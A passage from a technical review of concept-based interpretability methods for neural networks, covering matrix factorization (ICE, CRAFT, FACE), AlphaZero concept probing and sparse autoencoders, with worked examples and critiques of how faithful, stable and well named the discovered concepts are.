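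Their own method, SPACE, cuts images into squares, uses a heatmap to select the most important ones, and fills the input with copies of each selected square instead of enlarging it. It prepares the random pictures in the same way. In each of two example runs, it found a single crack concept with a score of 1.0. Repeating the squares also creates artificial edges, which the researchers consider mostly harmless in quality control because defects there rarely look like them.

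### One cluster per segment

Fel and colleagues also criticize ACE for putting each segment in only one cluster. Suppose a layer has two units, and the cluster centres are (10, 0) for wheels and (0, 10) for asphalt. A segment that shows a wheel on a road has activations of (8, 6). Its distance is about 6.3 from the wheel centre and 8.9 from the asphalt centre, so k-means assigns it only to the wheel cluster. If most wheel segments lie closer to their centre, step 5 then discards this one. Matrix factorization, which Fel and colleagues use instead, can describe the same segment as 0.8 times the wheel concept plus 0.6 times the asphalt concept.

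## Finding concepts by matrix factorization: ICE, CRAFT and AlphaZero

Describing a segment as 0.8 times the wheel concept plus 0.6 times the asphalt concept takes two sets of numbers: a direction for each concept, and the amount of each concept in the segment. *Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) finds both at once. It starts from a table A of activations, with one row per image (or piece of an image) and one column per unit, and approximates A by the product of two smaller tables:

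minimize ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W

The expression ‖A − UWᵀ‖² is the sum of squared differences between the entries of A and those of its approximation UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept written as a direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one image contains. The analyst chooses the number of concepts.

Suppose a layer has three units, and three segments produce these activations:

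| Segment | Activations | Amount of concept (1, 0, 1) | Amount of concept (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Asphalt | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Wheel on asphalt | (2, 3, 5) | 2 | 3 |

Two concepts reproduce all three rows exactly. The third row is the sum of the other two, so NMF represents that segment as containing both concepts. The third unit responds to wheels and to asphalt, so a method that examines one unit at a time would find it polysemantic.

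NMF allows no negative numbers, so concepts can add up but never cancel. If they could, a factorization might describe a wheel as a whole car minus its other parts. This constraint also limits NMF to layers whose activations are never negative, such as those after a ReLU.

### Different concepts with the same fit

A weakness of the method is that different sets of concepts can fit the same activations exactly. Suppose two images have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). The concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit them exactly, with each image containing some of both. The concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2) also fit exactly, but with each image containing only one concept. So do (3, 1) and (1, 3), and infinitely many other pairs. One analyst could therefore report two concepts mixed in different proportions, while another could report two separate kinds of image.

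More varied images can narrow the choice. An image with activations (3, 0) would rule out the concept pair (2, 1) and (1, 2), because an exact fit would need −1 of the second concept. In the wheel example, the zeros leave only one possible pair of concepts, apart from their order and scale. Real activations rarely narrow the choice this far, and Fel and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, acknowledge that the factorization is generally not unique.

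Finding the best factorization is also NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Programs usually alternate between improving U with W fixed and improving W with U fixed. They stop at a solution that small changes can't improve, and a different starting point may lead to different concepts.

### ICE

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced ACE's clustering with NMF and called the result ICE. For images of the usual size, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. ICE treats every position as a separate row of A, so 100 images of a class give 4,900 rows. It needs no segments or grey padding, and the amounts of a concept at an image's 49 positions form a rough map of where the concept appears.

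After this layer, the network averages over the positions and calculates a weighted sum for each class. The class score therefore splits into separate parts:

class score = Σ (average amount of the concept × its weight) + remainder + constant

A concept's weight is the dot product of its direction with the class's weights in the final layer. The remainder comes from what the concepts fail to reproduce. ICE can measure how much information the concepts lose, which ACE can't, by feeding the reconstructed activations UWᵀ back into the network and comparing the predictions with the original ones.

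Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close and clustering did worst. With at least 30 concepts per class, using the reconstructions from PCA or NMF lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percent. The test was easier than ordinary classification because it considered only the top five classes as possible answers.

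The order changed when 157 people judged the concepts. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images showed the same concept. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
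| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Each of the nine groups had only about 17 people. The clustering method grouped positions in the activation map, whereas ACE groups segments, so the study doesn't compare ICE with ACE directly.

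Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had understood a concept. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, those who saw PCA's concepts reported 78.3 percent confidence and those who saw NMF's reported 77.7 percent, although the NMF group was right about twice as often.

The test measured whether people could recognize a pattern, which is necessary for naming it but doesn't guarantee a good name. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) used ICE to collect candidate concepts for object detection networks. They then had a person check and label each one, because concepts found this way are not always meaningful. The labelled concepts went into a pool for use with TCAV, which was in effect a concept dictionary built partly with ICE.

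### CRAFT: from crops to sub-concepts

Fel and colleagues object that ICE finds concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the top of an image would count as a different concept from grass at the bottom. This doesn't follow from the method as Zhang and colleagues describe it, because each row of A describes one position without recording which one. A clearer difference is that each row in CRAFT describes a whole crop of an image:

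1. Collect images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not it is right. Leaving out its mistakes could hide a bias.
2. Cut out rectangular crops and enlarge them to the network's input size.
3. Record the activations in a late layer, averaged over positions, and factorize them with NMF.
4. If people can't understand a concept, take the 10 percent of crops that contain most of it and factorize their activations in an earlier layer.
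5. Measure how much each concept affects the class score.
6. Map each concept back to the pixels of individual images.

The crops in step 2 avoid ACE's grey padding, and modern networks often see crops during training anyway.

Step 4 addresses a problem with late layers. A network separates classes by gradually bringing images of the same class closer together, so different parts of a parachute photograph may have similar activations in a late layer. An earlier layer may still distinguish them. In a test, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people looked for the odd one out among five crops from the same class. Experts were right 70.2 percent of the time for the original concepts and 74.8 percent for the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. For the other participants, the figures were 61.1 and 67.0 percent, a difference that was just statistically significant.

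Participants also saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group it fitted better. About three-quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a crop will usually look like a better match for the smaller, more uniform group, however the method divides the concept.

### Measuring importance by turning concepts down

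CRAFT doesn't use TCAV's gradient to measure importance. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records how the class score Y changes. The *total Sobol index* of concept *i* is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all other multipliers)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every multiplier except the one for concept *i* is fixed. The index therefore includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others. For example, if the score is the product of two multipliers, both indices are 4/7, and their sum exceeds 1 because both include the concepts' combined effect.

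This solves TCAV's problem with scores that have levelled off. In the earlier snow example, the score stops rising once the amount of snow reaches 1. Multiplying an amount of 3 by random numbers between 0 and 1 sometimes brings it below 1, which lowers the score. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

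But variance has no sign, so a Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score. If one concept adds 3 to the score and another subtracts 4, their indices are 9/25 and 16/25, and the concept that counts against the class looks more important. A concept that is absent from an image also gets an index of zero there, because multiplying zero changes nothing. The method would therefore miss the encoded absences that Hesse and colleagues describe.

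### An astronaut mistaken for a shovel

For a new image, CRAFT keeps the concepts fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each that best reproduce the image's activations. It then calculates how these amounts would shift if the activations changed slightly, and traces the effect back to the pixels to produce a heatmap for each concept.

Fel and colleagues applied CRAFT to a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 had classified as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap shows which areas mattered but not what the network detected there. The two concepts CRAFT found most influential in this classification were "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when clearing snow. The network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training and responded to them as it did to ski pants.

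Like the basketball jerseys that ACE found, ski pants are unlikely to be on an analyst's list of concepts. But a person chose the name "ski pants" after looking at a few crops, and the direction might represent any thick, pale, wrinkled fabric. A more direct test of the explanation would be to replace the trousers in the photograph with something else and check whether the "shovel" score falls.

CRAFT also helped people predict what a classifier would do. In the comparison that included ACE, participants studied a classifier of huskies and wolves that had a bias for them to discover. CRAFT scored 1.53 with the heatmaps and 1.38 with the concepts alone, where 1 means no benefit. By the last session, participants with the full explanations correctly predicted 95.5 percent of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9 percent for those without any.

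The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. On leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15, barely above the best ordinary heatmaps at 1.13. On the two species of fox, where no method helped, it scored 0.87. The concepts seem to help most when the classifier relies on something people can easily see once someone points it out.

### One problem with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that ACE's clustering, PCA and NMF all solve the same problem. Each looks for a set of directions and a table of amounts whose product is as close as possible to A, and they differ only in the constraints they place on the directions and amounts. This is called *dictionary learning*, but the dictionary here is learned from activations, not written beforehand. Sparse autoencoders also fit this description.

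The table compares the three methods on a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes. The error is relative to the size of the activations. Instability measures how much the concepts changed when the researchers extracted them from different subsets of the images.

| Method | Constraint | Error | Amounts equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Each image contains exactly one concept | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
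| PCA | The concepts are perpendicular | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network calculates the amounts, and few are above zero | not tested | not tested | not tested |

NMF reproduces the activations almost as well as PCA, and its concepts are much more stable. This stability is reassuring because NMF has many possible solutions, but the test varied only the images, not the starting point of the calculation.

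Each constraint also makes certain concepts hard to find. PCA finds variation, so it may miss a dog's head if every image of the class shows one. Clustering can't represent combinations. NMF would be poor at finding a pattern that the network represents by reducing the activity of several units. These methods don't need a list of concepts, but the analyst's choice of constraint still influences what they find.

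A concept found by matrix factorization may be irrelevant to the model's answer, as may a concept that a probe can decode. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. Researchers therefore have to measure each concept's importance separately.

Measuring importance is simple in the layer just before the output, where a concept contributes its amount times its weight. A concept with a weight of 2 and an amount of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.5 and an amount of 4 contributes 2. TCAV's gradient depends only on the weight, so TCAV would rank the first concept higher. The researchers proved that four other methods, including removing one concept at a time, give the best possible ranking in this layer under three standard tests.

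Ranking concepts image by image can also show why a network makes mistakes. For a network that recognizes lemons, peel texture was the most important concept in 90 percent of images, and the network misclassified an orange as a lemon because of the orange's peel. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40 percent of the time.

### Whether the concepts account for the predictions

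NMF minimizes the error in reconstructing a layer's activations, regardless of how the network uses them. Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and the class score is five times the second number. If NMF reconstructs the activations as (10, 0), the error is only about 10 percent of their length, but the class score falls from 5 to 0.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found that this happens in practice. They took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, and ran the rest of the network. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100 to 40 percent. Their method, FACE, adds a term to the NMF objective:

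½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(predictions from A ‖ predictions from UWᵀ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ sets its weight. FACE kept accuracy at 100 percent for every class in the test. On ImageNet, the average divergence in the ResNet-34 was 0.220 with FACE and 0.240 with CRAFT. In a smaller network, MobileNetV2, it was 0.221 with FACE and 0.400 with CRAFT.

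The new term also changed which concepts ranked as most important. For rabbits, CRAFT's top concept was the head and FACE's was the fur on the body. For a network that recognizes gray hair, CRAFT highlighted hair, ICE highlighted the forehead and FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the example with (2, 1) and (1, 2), every exact factorization gives the same reconstructed activations and therefore the same predictions. The extra term is zero for all of them, so it can't show which concepts are right. FACE excludes sets of concepts that lose information the network needs, but more than one set may remain. Editing the hair and the face separately in the photographs would be a better test of what the network uses. Bhusal and colleagues also did not test whether people find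 FACE's concepts easier or harder to understand.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that if an explanation consists of concepts and importance scores, a user should be able to work out the network's answer from them with a simple calculation. ICE's test instead feeds reconstructed activations through the network and never uses the importance scores. When Kumar and Ahuja replaced the scores with random numbers, the test still reported a perfect explanation.

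Their measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's amount by its importance, adds up the results for each class, and compares these sums with the network's output. It correctly gave an error of zero when the "concepts" were the network's own final weights, and a high error when the importance scores were random. They then tested seven methods, four of which are shown in the table, on a ResNet-50 that recognizes the objects in Caltech-101, with five concepts per class. The probability error runs from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation shows how well the explanation reproduces the order of all the classes.

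| Explanation | Probability error | Same top class as the network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts and importance | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.07 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.15 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.37 |

Measured by probability error, CRAFT looks no better than random concepts, yet it usually identifies the right class. This may be largely because the explanation's probabilities are much smaller than the network's. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.89 and the explanation gives every class about 0.01, with slightly more for the right one, the top class is correct but the error is 0.88. Sobol indices are shares of variance, and CRAFT does not present them as weights for calculating a class score.

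However, scale can't explain why the rank correlations are low. CRAFT and ICE fit each class's concepts only to images of that class, so the "shovel" concepts may give meaningless results for a photograph of a piano. Adding concepts didn't solve this problem. These explanations can be useful for studying what a network responds to in images it classifies as shovels, but they don't show how it scores "shovel" relative to other classes.

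SURF works only for a network's final layer and doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts. In another test, Kumar and Ahuja used a vision transformer that estimates people's ages. They had to leave out ICE and CRAFT because the transformer's activations can be negative.

### Listed and unlisted concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or labels. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied its neural network with both a concept dictionary and NMF.

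Their dictionary combined the components that the chess program Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate a position, such as threats and the value of the pieces, with 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained linear probes for each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, at many stages of its training, on up to 100,000 positions from a database of human games.

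Many of the concepts became at least partly decodable. For a typical concept, the probes did poorly on the raw position and on the untrained network. They began to improve after about 32,000 training steps. In the trained network, their accuracy rose through the early blocks and levelled off by about the tenth. This is good evidence that training, and not just the input, made the concepts easier to decode. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation.

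The researchers also examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured. AlphaZero's activations may already take the coming capture into account, while Stockfish's score describes the position before it happens. The network therefore seems to represent a somewhat different assessment from the Stockfish score the probe was trained to predict. Stockfish's measure of threats likewise became easier to decode at first and then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger.

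The listed concepts stop becoming easier to decode about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks instead select moves or compute features that are not on the list.

They looked for such features with NMF. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), describes a factorization with 36 factors in each of the 20 blocks, or 720 in total. It illustrates four that the researchers could interpret. Four is a minimum, because they give no full count, but they report that most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. The list of predefined concepts also left the most unexplained in those layers.

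An unexplained factor could represent a chess idea that people have no word for, or an intermediate step in choosing a move, with little meaning on its own. It could also be a product of the method, since the researchers chose to use 36 factors and other factorizations might fit equally well. Repeating the factorization with different starting points and different numbers of factors would show which factors recur. Changing the amount of a recurring factor and observing AlphaZero's choice of moves would then show whether the network uses it.

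A later project, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. It found candidate directions without a predefined list of concepts, using earlier versions of AlphaZero to select complex positions. The researchers conveyed each concept through example positions instead of a name, and worked with four of the world's top grandmasters to show that people can understand and apply such concepts. A concept may therefore not need a name to be useful to expert players. The search was for concepts represented as directions, and the researchers note that others may be nonlinear.

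## Sparse autoencoders and the naming of discovered directions

ICE and CRAFT factorize the activations for each class separately, so each class gets its own short set of concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) usually learns one large set of directions from a whole dataset. The SAE is a small neural network that converts a layer's activations into amounts of many learned *features*, then rebuilds the activations from those amounts. Each feature has its own direction, and the SAE is trained to use only a few features for any one input.

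### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE makes two calculations:

**u** = ReLU(E(**h** − **b**) + **c**)

**ĥ** = D**u** + **b**

Here **h** is the layer's activation vector. The encoder E produces one amount for each feature, and the ReLU sets negative amounts to zero. The decoder D has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction. It multiplies each direction by its amount and adds up the results to get the rebuilt vector **ĥ**. The vectors **b** and **c** are learned constants. Training minimizes the average of

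‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ uᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. A *Top-K* SAE doesn't need this penalty because it keeps only the K largest amounts for each input and sets the rest to zero.

An SAE can learn more directions than the layer has units. Suppose a layer has two units and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the encoder uses the same three directions and the constants are zero, the activations (2, 0) give 2, −1 and −1 before the ReLU and 2, 0 and 0 after it. The decoder then returns exactly (2, 0). The SAE can recover any of the three features this way when it occurs alone. If the first two occur together, each in an amount of 1, the encoder outputs only 0.5 for each, because their directions are not perpendicular.

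NMF can reproduce a layer perfectly with one concept per unit, so fit can't be used to choose among larger sets of concepts. SAEs are also trained to keep few features active, which provides some basis for choosing. An SAE's directions and the activations it is trained on can contain negative numbers, so SAEs work on transformer layers that NMF can't handle.

### Names from the nearest word

An SAE is trained without concept labels, so its features have no names. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors. Because CLIP matches images with captions, the direction of a feature for stripes should resemble CLIP's vector for the word "striped". Rao and colleagues therefore compared each feature's direction with the vectors for the 20,000 most common English words and named the feature after the closest word.

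Some of the names worked well across datasets. For example, the feature named "asleep" responded to sleeping animals of different species. But the researchers had picked their examples from features whose directions closely matched a word. In a user study, people found the images for SAE features more consistent than those for CLIP's own units, but consistency fell as the match with the nearest word weakened.

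This method finds features without a predefined list of concepts, but it names them from a list of 20,000 words. A feature that matches none of the words still gets the closest one, as happens when CLIP-Dissect labels ordinary units. The analyst can at least detect a poor match from the cosine similarity between the direction and the word.

### Names from a language model

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extended the approach to networks other than CLIP. They build their model, M-CBM, as follows:

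1. Train an SAE on the network's activations and remove features that are almost never active.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, with the relevant areas highlighted. GPT-4.1 writes a short name, which must not be the name of a class.
3. Merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.
4. Have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not.
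5. Train a new concept layer on these labels, and a linear layer that predicts the class from the concept scores.

The researchers don't use the SAE's features directly as the bottleneck because a name is "only a hypothesis" about what a feature does. So in the finished model, "control knobs" means whatever GPT-4.1 labelled as control knobs. The name describes the new model more reliably, but it is less informative about the original network, whose feature may respond to something else. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, likewise warns that a classifier built from useful SAE features may not show how the original model computes its answers.

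To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts, on average, account for 95 percent of the contributions to a class score. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.7 and 0.3, the count is three, because the first two reach only 90 percent. The table shows accuracy when the average count is five.

| Model | CUB birds | Skin images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
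| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | not tested |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM comes within three to seven points of the ordinary network. Discover-then-Name had to use CLIP's features, while M-CBM used networks trained on each dataset, so the gap between the two methods doesn't only reflect the quality of their concepts.

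De Santis and colleagues confirmed that the original VLG-CBM's class-specific searches leak the class, so the modified version searches every image for every phrase. With random words as concepts, the original nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy on CUB while using only one or two concepts per prediction. M-CBM also has some leakage. Its real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words at three to five concepts per prediction, but about the same accuracy at ten or more.

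M-CBM also predicted its own concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.90 on CUB, compared with 0.62 for the modified VLG-CBM. However, GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for M-CBM, while an object detector supplied those for VLG-CBM. M-CBM's test images were also drawn from a set in which half the images strongly activated the feature, which may have made its concepts easier to predict. M-CBM's score measures how well it predicts GPT-4.1's labels, not whether those labels are correct.

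### Bottlenecks without names

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, identify each concept by a number instead of a name. They find the concepts with NMF, though they note that an SAE could replace it. The model measures how similar an image's activations are to each concept, subtracts a learned threshold and sets negative results to zero, so only concepts that clearly match the image affect the answer.

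On ImageNet, the model was 79.0 percent accurate, compared with 80.9 percent for the original network and 78.1 percent for a label-free CBM. It used an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per image, while the label-free CBM used 4,238 of 4,521.

Identifying a concept only by a number avoids giving it a misleading name, but a person then has to look at images that contain the concept to understand it. Schrodi and colleagues associate concept 1985 with the blade of a chainsaw, and removing the blade from a photograph greatly reduced the photograph's similarity to the concept. This is evidence that the concept depends on the blade in that photograph, but many other photographs would be needed to show that "saw blade" describes it in general.

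### How well a description predicts a feature

A good description should let someone predict which inputs activate a feature. *SAEExplainer* gives two examples from 2026 of descriptions that failed this test. One feature had the description "third-person singular verbs", but text written to match it didn't activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another feature's description mentioned web development instructions, but the feature responded to the programming language Dart.

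In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) tested descriptions more systematically on 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 *tokens* (words or fragments of words). For each letter of the alphabet, they looked for the most specific feature that responds to at least 70 percent of the tokens starting with that letter.

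Only 5 percent of the resulting matches were close. In the most common case, the feature responded to about 97 percent of the letter's tokens, but the total number of tokens it responded to was 2.7 times the number for that letter. As a description of such a feature, "starts with b" would have high precision but low recall. Nearly all tokens that start with *b* would activate the feature, but they would make up only about 36 percent (0.97 / 2.7) of the tokens that do. The feature for *b* also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Its meaning is closer to "b near the start", but no simple phrase described it exactly. For letters with overly broad features, the descriptions typically had F1 scores of only 0.55 to 0.65 on the whole vocabulary.

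The usual tests can hide this problem. A language model's description of the *b* feature scored 0.93 on a small held-out sample but had an F1 score of 0.55 on all tokens. Small samples often contain similar numbers of activating and non-activating inputs, which makes broad descriptions look better than they are. Suppose a feature responds to 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and its description matches 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. The description is right 92.5 percent of the time on a balanced sample. On the full set, it matches 900 tokens that activate the feature and 4,950 that don't, so its precision is only 15 percent.

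The language model found a description for 79 percent of randomly chosen features, but only 26 percent passed a test on held-out samples that required a balanced accuracy of at least 75 percent. The researchers also described the tokens that activate two features at once. For the 37 pairs with the best descriptions, average recall was 73 percent and average precision was 41 percent. These results come from single tokens without context, so they may not apply to features that respond to the meaning of a whole sentence.

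Results from other tests are more mixed. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* reports that descriptions based on real text matched 71 percent of new passages that activated the feature. Descriptions based on artificially generated examples matched only 38 percent, but they also wrongly matched fewer passages that did not activate it. In an informal check, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* found that about half of the feature descriptions were near-perfect and the rest tended to be too broad. For example, a feature might activate on "Tom" only after "Hello", but if "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data, neither the description nor its test will reveal that condition.

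Matching features with human labels can hide similar gaps. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the feature that best matched the CUB label "orange upperparts" responded to birds with orange plumage, but not specifically to orange upper parts.

### Features compared with linear probes

A linear probe trained on labelled tokens can recognize a token's first letter even when the SAE's features for that letter are inactive. In one SAE, the feature for *s* missed 682 test tokens that start with *s*. In 486 of these cases, the probe was right and another feature carried the information about the letter. Researchers call this *absorption*. A single feature for the letter sequence "st" accounted for 306 of the 486 cases. It responded to "stasis" but also to "estanding", so it wasn't simply a more specific version of the *s* feature.

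Absorption depends heavily on how many features the SAE may use at once. In the largest Top-K SAEs with only 20 to 40 active features, it affected 22 to 32 percent of the tokens that the probe classified correctly. With at least 160 active features, it affected at most 2.4 percent in any Top-K SAE. But allowing more active features can also make a letter's main feature respond to other letters. With 640, the main feature for a letter responded to at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters on average.

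The probe is trained on labels, so it's not surprising that it recognizes letters more reliably. This is a good reason to train a probe when the analyst already knows which concept to look for. An SAE is more useful for finding concepts that the analyst hasn't thought of.

### Different features from different starting weights

If an SAE recovered the directions a network uses, training it again should give the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights, yet they shared 30 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

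In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement among smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each, and counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Most features appeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The two studies used different models, layers and numbers of features, any of which could help explain the gap between 30 and 75 percent.

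Removing the stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features usually responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words, while stable ones more often represented phrases or groups of related meanings.

Different SAEs found different directions, but these lay in roughly the same part of the activation space, so the unstable features weren't just noise. As with NMF, more than one set of directions can fit the same activations.

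Stability doesn't prove that the network uses a feature, since SAEs with the same design could repeatedly divide the activations in the same artificial way. A plausible description doesn't prove it either, since Heap and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, got plausible descriptions from SAEs trained on language models with random weights.

### An SAE finds the shapes it can represent

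An ordinary SAE feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If the examples of a concept lie in the middle of the activation space, surrounded by other concepts, no single flat boundary can separate them from everything else. Zhang, Lin and Lee created such a case with artificial data. The best single feature had an F1 score of 0.405, but seven features together reached 0.887. In a Top-K SAE, whether a feature is active also depends on how strongly the others are activated, which gives features more complicated boundaries, and three features reached 0.958.

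An analyst who looks only at single features could conclude that the network doesn't represent a concept, when the real limitation is the shape of the features. Zhang, Lin and Lee cite similar failures to separate complicated concepts in *Projecting Assumptions*, by Hindupur and colleagues. An SAE removes the need to choose concepts in advance, but its design and the number of active features still affect which concepts it can find.

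### Concept cones

An SAE has no list of correct answers, so researchers need another way to judge its features. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares them with the concepts of a CBM trained on human labels. Each model combines a set of directions in non-negative amounts, and all the vectors it can produce this way form a *cone*.

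For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (1, 1) contains their sum, (2, 1). It doesn't contain (0, 1), because that would require subtracting (1, 0). If the SAE has learned a human concept, a few of its directions should combine to give the CBM's direction for that concept. *Coverage* measures how much of the CBM's directions the SAE can reproduce this way.

Coverage failed an important check, because on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 it was higher for an SAE with random weights (0.87) than for a trained one (0.17). Random directions point in many different ways, so they can form a wide cone without representing anything meaningful. The trained SAE did better on a second measure, how well an SAE's features predict the CBM's concept values. Its features explained 71 percent of the variance, compared with 32 percent for the random SAE. On CUB, however, the random SAE still explained 85 percent, compared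 with 96 percent for the trained one. Rocchi and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together.

They also found that about twice as many features as units gave the best balance between covering the CBM's concepts and matching them individually. But their main comparison used a jointly trained CBM, whose concept values can contain leaked information, so an SAE that matches them may not have found the named concepts. They report similar conclusions for other types of CBM.

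### Concept frustration

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to detect when a human concept list is missing a concept. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows only two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But because the Earth is round, both distances shrink as the traveller descends below the surface. Depth, the missing concept, breaks the relationship the traveller expects between the two distances.

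The researchers call this *frustration*. To measure it, they take two known concepts from a CBM and one feature from an SAE, and calculate three similarities between −1 and 1. The concepts are in frustration if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Z is the similarity between the known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ are their similarities to the SAE feature. Suppose Z = −0.6, S₁ = 0.7 and S₂ = 0.5. The known concepts oppose each other, but both align with the feature. The product of S₁ and S₂ is 0.35, which has the opposite sign to Z, so there is frustration with a strength of 0.35.

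The similarities measure whether small steps along two directions change an ordinary network's answer in the same way, averaged over inputs for which the network is uncertain. They therefore depend on more than the angle between the directions, and directions that don't affect the answer have little influence on them.

In 600 simulated datasets, concept bottleneck models were less accurate when hidden concepts contradicted the known ones than when they reinforced them. The accuracy of ordinary networks did not differ significantly between the two cases, so the contradictions had not made the task harder. The frustration measure detected the contradictions, but a version of it based on ordinary angles did not do so reliably.

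Parisini and colleagues also tested the measure on real data. One task was to recognize sarcastic headlines from positive and negative sentiment, with the intensity of the sentiment as the missing concept. The other was to distinguish gulls from terns by their white upper parts and gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the missing concept. In both tasks, frustration fell when the researchers added the missing concept to the CBM.

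The evidence from these two tasks is limited. Both results were only just significant (p = 0.0488), and they came from ten training runs on overlapping data, which makes the p-values less reliable. The researchers also chose concepts they knew would conflict, so they showed that the measure responds to a known gap, but not that it can find an unknown one. The measure would also miss a concept that affects the answer but is unrelated to the known concepts. When it does detect a conflict, someone still has to work out what the SAE feature represents.

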